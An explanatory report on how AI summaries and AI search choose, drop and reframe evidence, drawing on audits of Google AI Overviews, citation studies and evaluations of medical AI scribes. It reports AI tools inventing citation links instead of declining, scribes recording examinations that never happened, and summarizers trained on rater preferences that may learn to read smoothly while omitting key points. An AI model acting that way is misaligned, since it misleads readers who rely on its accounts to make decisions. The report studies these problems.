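# How AI summaries select and reframe evidence, and what that does to human judgment

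## What an AI summary is and what it can do to evidence

An AI summary is a shorter text that a language model writes from one or more longer ones. Examples include the answer Google shows above its search results, a meeting recap, a digest of a patient's hospital notes, and the paragraph a chatbot returns when someone pastes in a report and asks for the gist. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over.

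An AI summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because summarizing means choosing what to include, how much space to give each point and how to word it. These choices matter most when the reader has to make a judgment, such as about a treatment, a purchase or a vote, and has only the summary to base it on. A summary can also contain false statements, which is the more obvious worry.

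### From documents to summary

The source set is the group of documents that a person or a program gives a model to summarize, and source selection is the choice of those documents. Sometimes the reader selects them by uploading a file. In a meeting tool, the source set is what people said in the meeting, and in a hospital it may be the notes from one patient's stay. In search, software selects the sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes an AI Overview, the AI-written summary on many of Google's result pages, as the output of a custom Gemini model that works alongside the older ranking system. The model writes from web pages that the system has just retrieved, and the overview links to them. A page outside the source set can affect the overview only through what the model retained from its training.

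A model asked for a short summary usually chooses its points as it writes, although a developer can make it list the main points first. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measures those choices from the outside by having 13 models summarize documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. It assumes that the information a model drops first as the summaries get shorter is what the model treats as least important. In one set of documents, 200 abstracts of randomized medical trials, even the ten-word summaries tended to keep the focus of the study and the condition being treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

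The shortest summaries tended to keep the topic but omit those later details, which readers need to tell a strong result from a weak one. Only about a quarter of the abstracts dealt with adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently, so the models were not simply dropping whatever was rare.

As it selects what to include, the model also merges sentences, replaces technical words with plain ones and cuts qualifiers. Any of these changes can alter how certain or favourable a finding looks.

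### Six findings in three sentences

Suppose a council has tried a 20 mph speed limit for a year on streets where the limit used to be 30, and its officers have written a report with six findings. Three favour keeping the lower limit:

- Injury collisions on the trial streets fell from 20 to 14.
- Average speeds on those streets fell by 3 mph.
- In a survey, 58% of residents felt safer crossing the road.

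Three count against it:

- Injury collisions fell by about as much on similar streets that kept the old limit.
- Bus journeys through the area took two minutes longer.
- The scheme cost twice its budget.

A councillor who has no time to read the report on a trial of a lower speed limit asks for a three-sentence summary. One model returns: "Injury collisions on the trial streets fell from 20 to 14. Average speeds fell by 3 mph. Most residents in a survey felt safer crossing the road." Another returns: "Injury collisions fell by about as much on similar streets that kept the old limit. Bus journeys took two minutes longer. The scheme cost twice its budget." Every sentence in both summaries is true, but the first summary would probably lead the councillor to keep the lower limit and the second to scrap it.

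Two scores help to describe what has happened. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports, and coverage is the share of the source's important points that the summary contains:

faithfulness = supported statements in the summary ÷ all statements in the summary

coverage = important source points in the summary ÷ all important source points

Both summaries have a faithfulness of 3/3 and a coverage of 3/6. A checker who asks whether the report supports each sentence will pass both.

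Coverage at least shows that half the report is missing, but not which half. There are 20 ways to choose three findings out of six, and all 20 get the same pair of scores. Two of them are wholly one-sided, like the summaries above, and the other 18 split two to one, nine in each direction. A model that picked at random would therefore produce a wholly one-sided summary one time in ten. Models don't pick at random, and one that habitually puts benefits before costs could produce the same one-sided summary every time.

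Low coverage is not a fault in itself, since any summary must leave things out. It becomes a problem when the summary leaves out something in the source that matters to the reader's question, which is called an omission. Some omissions only leave the reader uninformed, while others mislead. Without the bus times, the councillor is unaware of one drawback. Without the similar streets, the fall from 20 to 14 becomes misleading, because the councillor will credit it to the new limit when the report gives a good reason not to. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), which presents a method for detecting omissions, lists decisions, qualifications, quantities and conditions as the kinds of content whose loss can change a source's meaning in this way. It also explains that omissions are hard to catch because, unlike false claims, they leave no text in the summary for a checker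 to inspect.

Someone also has to decide which points are important before coverage can be measured. In the example the six findings are given, but a hospital record may run to thousands of sentences. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays, separately assesses whether a sentence in the notes belongs in the summary and whether its content appears there. It learns the first from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. For the second, it grades the content as stated directly, reflected indirectly or missing. Learning from past summaries is a sensible way to get a standard of importance, though it will carry over whatever those clinicians habitually left out.

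A summary can include all six findings about the speed limit and still slant the evidence by reweighting or reframing it. Reweighting means giving a point more or less prominence than the source does. A writer could spend three sentences on collisions, speeds and residents, then mention costs, bus times and the other streets in a closing clause, and the summary would score 6/6 for coverage. Reframing means changing a point's tone, certainty or scope while keeping its subject. "Injury collisions on the trial streets fell from 20 to 14" might become "lower limits make streets safer", which turns one year's count on a few streets into a general claim about cause. Whether a faithfulness check catches this depends on how strictly the checker interprets "supports".

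Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured simple forms of both reframing and selection. To measure reframing, they had a model label the tone of each source and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. Across four models and two kinds of text, Amazon product reviews and broadcast news interviews, the tone differed in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and reversals between positive and negative were rare. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the opening third of the source clearly more than the middle third, which suggests that the summary gave extra weight to whatever came first. The models were mostly small, and the best known was GPT-3.5-turbo, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

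The sentence-by-sentence check in the example has a close counterpart in medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's text) that its authors had deployed to check AI-written clinical notes. If a note left out information that was in the transcript, the judge was not to flag this as an error. There can be good reasons to test faithfulness separately from coverage. But a note that left out a patient's allergy would pass this test as long as everything in it was true, and catching the omission would require another test.

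### How common AI summaries are

More people encounter AI summaries in search than anywhere else, often without asking for one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, and that AI Mode, a conversational version of search, had more than 1 billion. These are the company's own counts, and a monthly user may have seen only one overview. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a US location in March and April 2026, and an overview appeared for 13.7% of them. Overviews were much more common for queries phrased as questions (64.7%) than for other queries (9.5%). The same paper cites a randomized experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

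Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. Of these, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. This uncertainty fits what Xu and colleagues suspect, that many readers do not realize a machine wrote the answer.

Chatbots are the other large channel. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults use them, 42% to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini app alone had passed a billion monthly users by late October 2026. Not every chatbot answer summarizes a set of sources, and these figures don't separate out the answers that do. More directly, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets use chatbots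 for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 34% of those users ask for summaries. So perhaps one respondent in thirty asks a chatbot for news summaries, and only 1% call AI their main source of news. In Canada and the UK, summarizing was the most common use.

Workplace figures are less specific. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup report, found that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, with 15% using it daily, most often for writing, research and problem-solving. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) classed 49% of more than 100,000 chats with the company's Copilot assistant as support for cognitive work, such as analysing and evaluating information, and 15% as finding information. All of these categories presumably include some summarizing, but neither report gives a figure for it.

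In a Software Finder survey reported in Tech.co's *Study*, 19% of employees said they use AI to take notes, and 29% said they had used AI notes or summaries to avoid meetings. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless some people tried the tools and stopped, or rely on notes from a colleague's tool, and they deserve little weight. The practice itself is easy to document. Microsoft's *‘Putting your meetings in your earbuds’* describes employees who catch up on a missed meeting by listening to a podcast-style recap, where they would once have read the transcript or replayed the recording. Microsoft (2026) also told customers that from October 2026, its meeting software, Teams, would be able to write a recap without saving any transcript or recording, to suit organizations whose compliance policies call for that. Someone who missed such a meeting could check the recap only against the memories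 of the people who were there.

The best evidence that AI summaries are used in medicine is indirect. The judge in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* was part of a production system, so AI-written clinical notes are already in use, but this doesn't show how many records now contain them. AI summaries are spreading to personal records too. At the May event, Pichai also introduced Daily Brief, a morning digest of a user's inbox, calendar and tasks that he described as "built for skimming". He presented its ability to prioritize as an advantage over just summarizing.

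### What is old and what is new

People were selecting evidence for others long before language models existed. Newspaper editors cut agency copy, aides condense a thick file to a page for a minister, and scientists write abstracts, which are all that many readers read. Any of them can mislead with true sentences, and an aide could have written either of the speed-limit summaries. Comparing the councillor with someone who reads the whole report would also be unfair, because without the summary the councillor might read nothing.

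One difference is scale. An aide briefs one minister, while a single AI system writes for an enormous number of readers. When one newspaper leaves out a finding, readers of another may still come across it, and the two papers can argue about it in public. If a search engine repeats an omission to everyone who asks the same question, those readers have no competing summary beside it. Switching to another company's model may not help much. The 13 models in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had broadly similar priorities, and models from the same family did not consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families.

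Human and AI summaries also follow different rules of selection. A good editor's judgment is partly unwritten, but a newspaper has a style guide, many medical journals prescribe the headings of an abstract, and a minister can ask the aide why the bus times are missing. Developers write some instructions for their models, such as the clause about omissions in the clinical judge. But models learn most of their selection criteria in training, and no one wrote those criteria down.

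On the evidence so far, asking a model what is important does not reveal what it will keep in a summary. In one study, models' ratings of how important various questions were did not match what the same models kept in their summaries. The models' selections also agreed only weakly with the ratings of 18 experts in the relevant fields, though part of that mismatch may come from the method, because the experts rated types of question rather than particular documents. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024, and later models' ratings may match their summaries more closely.

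The councillor with the favourable summary reads it carefully, asks herself whether a fall from 20 collisions to 14 is large enough to matter, thinks about the residents who feel safer, and votes to keep the speed limit. Every step of her reasoning may be sound, but she has weighed only the evidence that the model happened to keep. The summary left out the similar streets, the buses and the budget, and nothing in its three sentences shows that this evidence exists.

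## How AI systems choose which sources to use

The councillor chose the report she wanted shortened, but a resident who asks a search engine or chatbot "do 20 mph limits work?" leaves the choice of sources to software. The model usually writes from pages that a search system has just fetched, as in AI Overviews, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Material can drop out at every step between the question and the answer. Outsiders can usually see only the question, the answer and the links beside it, so researchers know a good deal about citations but much less about the steps before them.

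### From a question to a set of pages

An AI system may answer without searching for sources. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental-health questions, sent 380 requests through developer interfaces to each of three models that could search. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched on 50.3% of requests, Google's gemini-3.5-flash on about 88%, and Sonar, which has no option to skip the search, on all of them. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters. Those answers came from what the model had retained in training, and nobody can list the documents behind them.

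When an AI system searches the web, it usually rewrites the question first. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". CHS-114 is one particular drug, and ChatGPT presumably searches for it because it appeared in the first results. ChatGPT would not run a similar follow-up search for a drug missing from those results.

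Google describes a similar technique called query fan-out, in which the model sends several related queries at once. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", these might cover the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing them. These go beyond the question, which didn't mention avoiding chemicals. But with these three queries, the system wouldn't search for reasons to leave the weeds alone, and readers of its answer can't tell which queries it didn't send.

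The search system then retrieves and ranks eligible pages. Google considers only pages that it has indexed and can show with a snippet, on sites included in its generative AI features. OpenAI asks sites to allow its crawler, the program that collects pages. A newspaper that blocks the crawler may be missing from the answer, however good its reporting is.

Even among eligible pages, the results vary from run to run, and someone who asks once sees only one run. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), which covers ChatGPT versions 5.2 to 5.5, found that pages retrieved more often across repeated runs were more likely to be cited. Results also differ between products. In *Sources of Truth*, gpt-5.4-mini cited 21 domains (websites) in English through the developer interface, while the consumer version of ChatGPT cited 641. Studies that use only the developer interface may therefore be a poor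 guide to what the public sees.

The model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context, at once. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a further ranking step that scores the retrieved documents for relevance and credibility, after which the model writes from selected passages. The system can therefore select a page but leave out the paragraph containing its main qualification. This may be the most important loss for a reader weighing evidence, and it is the hardest to study because the companies don't show which passages the model received.

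### From the pages to the answer

Pages that reach the model do not contribute equally. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, separate the choice of a page as a citation from its "absorption", meaning how much the page contributes to the answer. They analysed answers to 602 prompts and used a score between 0 and 1 for each cited page:

influence = 0.20 × repeated citation + 0.15 × early first citation + 0.20 × share of paragraphs covered + 0.25 × similarity of vocabulary + 0.20 × shared two- and three-word phrases

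ChatGPT cited an average of 6.88 pages per prompt, with a mean influence score of 0.27. Google cited 12.06 and Perplexity, an AI search service, cited 16.35, but their mean scores were only about 0.06. Some of this gap is expected, because each page's share of an answer tends to shrink as the number of pages grows. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since Google cited fewer than twice as many pages as ChatGPT but its score was less than a quarter of ChatGPT's. However, the score measures how closely a page resembles the answer, so a page can score high without having shaped it.

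Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, report that nearly 40% of citations on four Chinese platforms never entered the body of the answer. Only 8.3% of the brands in the cited material appeared in the answers, so someone choosing a product would not see most of the alternatives there, even though the links were still available. The authors work for AI visibility companies, which is a reason for some caution.

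Content also reaches answers without a citation. About 13% of the brand mentions that Zhen and colleagues examined matched nothing in the pages cited at the time. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the sites that models visited, according to their logs, with the sites they cited. A quarter of GPT-4o's answers and 92% of Gemini's cited nothing. These are old models and the logs may be incomplete, but uncited answers still occur. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and 327 of the 3,481 AI Overviews they collected had no citations. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones, though the difference was smaller when the analysis was repeated with shorter questions.

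Overviews without citations scored about as well against doctors' criteria as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the system writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages. They could not test this explanation. If it is right, the system did not use some of the linked pages to write the answer.

### How the wording of a question steers the result

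If the resident asks "why are 20 mph limits a waste of money?", the rewritten queries may well keep the premise that they are. An ordinary results page might reflect it too, but its headlines would at least come from several publishers, one of which might disagree.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) summarizes experiments on this kind of one-sided searching by Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024). People who used AI search asked for and read a narrower range of views than people who used a conventional search engine. When the AI expressed opinions, it tended to reinforce what the person already thought. The models tested are now well out of date. Query fan-out could in principle counteract the problem by adding queries that look for opposing views.

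Later work also shows that a prompt's wording matters, but it mostly measures how many sources are cited. In data from Zhang and colleagues, Google's average rose from 14.05 citations to 15.90 when prompts explicitly asked for sources, while ChatGPT's fell from 7.30 to 6.15. ChatGPT cited only 3.4 pages on average for prompts with several constraints, so people who spell out their requirements may get an answer based on fewer pages. These counts don't show which side the pages took, so they can't establish whether current systems correct for the slant of a one-sided question or follow it.

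An AI system's search can be shaped by information from outside the question. OpenAI explains that if a user has turned on ChatGPT's memory and once mentioned being vegan, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan ones. This is helpful for finding a restaurant, but it would be less helpful if a remembered political opinion shaped a search about a policy, although OpenAI's example does not show that this happens.

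### Which pages Google's overviews cite

In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues also recorded which pages the overviews cited. Over 40 days, they collected trending queries in 19 topic categories and submitted them from a fresh browser profile so that search history could not affect the results. The 55,393 queries produced 7,583 overviews, with a median of eight citations. About half of the queries were about sports, so the sample does not represent what people ask in general.

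On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, and only 31.5% were among the first five results. A reader who scrolls down to check an overview will therefore find many of its sources missing from the results.

This does not mean that the sources are worse. Xu and colleagues rated domains on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and crowd judgments of credibility, on which Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The cited domains that were absent from the first page scored slightly higher than those that were on it. Only 14.2% of all the overviews' citations went to social media, video and forum sites, compared with 49.9% of first-page links. Whether the overview improves on the ordinary results depends on how far down the page one looks:

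| First-page links compared | Mean credibility of overview citations | Mean credibility of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The sources cited in the AI overview are, on average, clearly rated higher than the full set of links on the first page of search results. Someone who would have opened only the top result gets slightly lower-rated sources from the overview, but it draws on more pages. The ratings cover whole sites rather than individual pages, and about 40% of the citations and half of the first-page links had no rating.

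The health audit by Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited 44.4% of the top five results. The pages they cited scored slightly lower than those results on four of six criteria, such as whether a page discloses its funding. This is mostly consistent with the audit by Xu and colleagues, which also found no advantage for overviews when the comparison used only the top five results. Agnoli and colleagues also found more commercial health publishers among the citations, and fewer academic and government sites.

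Xu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Aral and colleagues, who used data from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search cited more low-credibility sources and fewer small sites than traditional search. Xu and colleagues point out that Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad classes, which hides differences within a class. But when Xu and colleagues repeated their own whole-page comparison with ratings from the same organization, Media Bias/Fact Check, the overviews' sources still rated higher, so the type of rating can't fully explain the conflict. Google may have improved its source selection between the two studies, or the different queries may account for the result.

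### A few large sites and some machine-written pages

Search engines have always sent most people to a small number of sites. In the 2026 audit, the overviews' citations were less concentrated than the first-page links they appeared with. The five most common sites received 20.0% of the overviews' citations, compared with 47.0% of first-page links. YouTube received the most citations, at 5.49%, followed by Wikipedia.

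Other services vary widely in how much they rely on a small group of sites. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put the same set of questions to ten AI search platforms and measured the share of citations that went to each platform's 20 most-cited domains. The share ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin, owned by the Chinese company Baidu. Ownership seems to affect which sites are cited. Baidu's own sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms, and ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of the citations on its service, Doubao. This does not prove that either company deliberately favors its own sites, since it may simply have better access to them.

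The platforms also differed in which sites they cited. On average, two platforms' top-20 lists had six or seven sites in common, an overlap of 0.201 (shared domains divided by distinct domains across both lists). Asking a second service may therefore be a better check on source selection than on summarizing, where models from different companies emphasized broadly similar content. This check is still imperfect because different sites can repeat the same material.

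Some of the pages that AI systems cite were themselves written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate. But if that page summarizes other pages, anything it left out will also be missing from the new answer, and the reader would have to trace the evidence back through both summaries to find it.

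### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. A cited page contradicted 2.66% of the claims, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.39%. The largest group of unsupported claims, 6.98% of the total, were those the researchers labeled "omitted".

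The label is confusing. It means that the claim is in the overview but in none of the cited pages. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which no cited page mentioned. Here the overview added unsupported material, whereas in the speed-limit example the summary left out the bus times. The audit did not check for material that was left out, so an overview could drop every caveat in its eight sources and still get a perfect score.

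The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is also probably too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

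Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check in answers to health questions (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). This is much lower than the 94.8% in Xu and colleagues' audit, where health was the best category. The questions explain some of the difference, since trending searches are short, while the health questions averaged 44 words and many described complicated cases. The checking methods also differed. Neither number can safely be used as the error rate of AI Overviews in general.

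A further problem with news is that AI search tools may not link to the original article. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that returned the original among the first three results of an ordinary Google search. According to Aral and colleagues, the tools cited the wrong source 60% of the time. Some invented links or pointed to copies on other sites, and the tools seldom declined to answer when they couldn't identify the article. Licensing deals did not guarantee publishers a correct citation.

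That test is now 21 months old, and the tools in it, such as Grok-2 and an early version of Grok-3, have successors. The 2026 audits don't replace it, because they check whether a cited page supports a statement. A copied article can pass that check even if the AI doesn't name the newspaper that did the reporting.

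## What summaries leave out

To measure omissions, researchers list the important points in a source and check whether each one appears in the summary. The audits of AI Overviews did not do this. Most of the researchers who have done it are in medicine, where they can compare an AI-written note with a record of the consultation. They agree that omission is common, but their figures depend heavily on who counted and how.

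### Why models leave things out

The most obvious cause of omissions is length. A three-sentence summary can't include everything in its source. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) describes a test of six older models on 30 patents. The models that wrote shorter summaries tended to omit critical technical details or key claims, but those summaries scored well for accuracy because they contained nothing invented.

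Models also learn what to keep by training on earlier summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of this method at OpenAI. The researchers collected 123,169 posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) by the person who wrote the post, and trained a model to predict those summaries. A model trained this way picks up those writers' habits, including what they tended to leave out. The training also doesn't distinguish serious mistakes, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym.

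The researchers then paid people to compare pairs of summaries and choose the better one. A second model learned to predict those choices, and the researchers trained the summarizing model to raise this score:

score = predicted preference − β × log(new model's probability of the summary ÷ earlier model's probability of it)

The last term is a penalty for moving too far from the model that had learned from the Reddit authors, and β sets its size. The authors' habits therefore still influence the result after the raters have made their choices.

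The raters whose preferences train a summarizer can make omissions more or less common. Raters who have only skimmed the source can tell whether a summary reads well but may not notice that an important point is missing, and a model trained on their choices could learn to write smoothly while omitting such points. Similarly, raters in an earlier project thought highly of summaries that its researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the new summaries improved most clearly in coverage. Greater length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over a model trained only on summaries by the source texts' own writers. So training on preferences can reduce omissions, at least when the raters know the source well.

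### What audits of medical notes found

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes. Researchers and medical residents read aloud 11 scripts based on real appointments, and the residents checked the scribes' notes for errors. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on recordings of 14 simulated appointments. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on written transcripts rather than audio.

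Omissions were the most common error in all three audits, but they made up less than a quarter of the verified errors in the largest study. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted.

| Study | What wrote the notes | Notes | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
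| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | 44 | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes, one of them free | 70 | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 42 | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | 565 | 23.1% |

The three audits are not fully independent, because Anderson and colleagues used the same 14 cases as Kernberg and colleagues, and the three teams overlap. The share of errors that are omissions also doesn't measure how much a note left out, since a nearly perfect note with one omission would score 100%. More usefully, Anderson and colleagues found that the four commercial scribes left out between 13.3% and 18.7% of the key facts in a consultation, and the free one left out 34.1%.

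Fox and colleagues used AI models to find and check errors. One model proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two models then examined each of these and were instructed to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 errors that survived were spread over 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). These failures include omissions, invented names, and records of physical examinations that never happened.

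This procedure makes omissions harder to confirm than fabrications. A checker can compare a drug dose with the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. It also didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading. The researchers examined 40 rejected omissions and found that 10 were rejected for this reason.

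When Fox and colleagues gave one of the models a more lenient instruction and had it recheck a fifth of the notes, the share with at least one failure rose from 28% to 97%. Strictness therefore greatly affects the headline rate. It explains less of the gap in the table, because omissions made up at most 34% of errors under each of the four standards they compared. Human reviewers may be better at noticing what is missing, or may expect more of a note.

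The results agree more closely when researchers count notes with omissions rather than individual errors. Fox and colleagues verified an omission in 15.4% of notes, and they cite a pilot in which physicians reported omissions in 18% of 356 notes that AI had drafted for them. Probably about one note in six contains an omission that a strict reviewer would uphold, though a more demanding reviewer would find many more.

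Summaries of existing medical records show a similar problem. *OmitEHR* cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements that the record does not support). In its own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized 25 hospital stays, and software suggested ten possible omissions for each summary. Clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten. An omission counted if at least one of two clinicians accepted it, and each suggestion came with an AI-written explanation that may have made it more persuasive. The count also excludes any omission that the software did not suggest.

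### Company reports and books

LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes a finance paper by Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal, revised in July 2026, that measures both omission and injection (material the model adds). Grieser and colleagues had four models summarize the risk sections of annual reports and earnings call transcripts from S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2024. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, which are well behind current models.

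Analysts turn summaries like these into data, for example by counting how many companies mention a particular risk. Random omissions would add noise to the count and make every risk look somewhat rarer. But if a model regularly omitted one kind of risk, that risk would look rare compared with the others, and a larger sample would not correct this.

Summaries of books are harder to check because the checker has to read the whole book. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues recruited people to assess AI summaries of recent books they had already read, covering 26 books in all. The readers found that the summaries left out important parts of the stories and gave too much weight to events near the end. The AI models tested are now several generations old.

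A newer comparison still favours human writers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material including very long documents and European laws. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary ranked the human one above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. Newer models have since come out, and informativeness ratings do not count omissions.

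The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so lack of space can't explain why the models' summaries were less informative. Training models to please readers who judge mainly by style would produce this result, but the study did not examine how the companies trained their models.

### Whether the same facts go missing each time

If a model dropped facts at random, a reader could probably recover many of them by asking for a second summary. A second summary would not help if the model dropped the same facts every time.

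Kernberg and colleagues ran each transcript through ChatGPT-4 three times. On average, 53% of the key facts came out right in all three notes and nearly 30% in one or two of them, which leaves about 17% that never did. A typical fact therefore came out right about two-thirds of the time. If every fact had had that same chance in each run, about 30% would have been right in all three notes and only 4% in none. The results from Anderson and colleagues allow a similar calculation for five different scribes, using each one's own accuracy:

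| | Right every time | Right sometimes | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, three runs | 53% | about 30% | about 17% |
| Expected by chance | 30% | 67% | 4% |
| Five scribes, one run each | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Expected by chance | 21% | 79% | 0.1% |

Both studies found more agreement than chance would produce, so some facts are consistently easier to lose than others. There was still plenty of variation, so a second summary, preferably from a different product, would recover some of the missing facts but not all. The calculation is rough because it counts facts that a note got wrong as "not right" along with those it left out. ChatGPT-4 also did worse on longer transcripts, so some of the agreement may reflect harder cases rather than facts that are easier to lose.

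Some error patterns are specific to one product. Fox and colleagues found 53 errors, all from one of the three scribes they studied, in which the note lacked a diagnosis that the clinician had given aloud. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The errors occurred in both of that scribe's note formats. All three scribes made errors about allergies and medication, though some of those were inventions rather than omissions.

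Summaries of research seem especially likely to lose details about how a study was done. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models answered questions about cancer research papers. Most of their omissions were minor, but on questions about method they often failed to consider sample size, the country of the study and possible errors. This fits the earlier finding that very short summaries of medical trials usually lacked the study design and statistical significance. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives the example of an AI answer about how researchers had tested a microphone. The answer named all four measurements but left out conditions such as the sound pressure and the testing environment. The example doesn't show how often this type of error happens.

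The idea that models drop whatever comes last has less support. Alessa and colleagues found that some summaries emphasized the beginning of the source, while the readers in *FABLES* found too much emphasis on the end. These studies also don't test whether models drop minority findings, such as the one trial in ten with the opposite result. The nearest evidence is that summaries of medical trials usually kept adverse effects, which is mildly reassuring.

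### Summaries of summaries

Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that a small error in an AI-drafted clinical note can grow as it moves through a patient's record, because people copy and summarize signed notes and other AI tools use them as input. An error can grow in the same way when a committee paper summarizes a report, an assistant summarizes the paper in an email, and a chatbot summarizes the email.

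If every round keeps a share *c* of the important points it receives, the share left after *n* rounds is *c* to the power *n*. With three rounds that each keep 80%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If a text is summarized three times in a row, and each summary keeps 80% of the points in the version before it, about 51% of the original points survive, even though each summary looks respectable when compared with the text it came from. A rate of 80% is realistic, since the five scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested left out about 20% of key facts on average. At 90% per round, 73% of the points would survive, and at 70% only 34% would.

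A summary can also keep a finding but drop the fact that explains it. The councillor's summary gave the fall in collisions on the trial streets but not the similar fall elsewhere, which weakens the evidence that the trial caused it. Suppose each finding has an independent 80% chance of surviving each round of summarizing. After three rounds, a councillor who still sees the fall on the trial streets has a 49% chance of not seeing the fall elsewhere.

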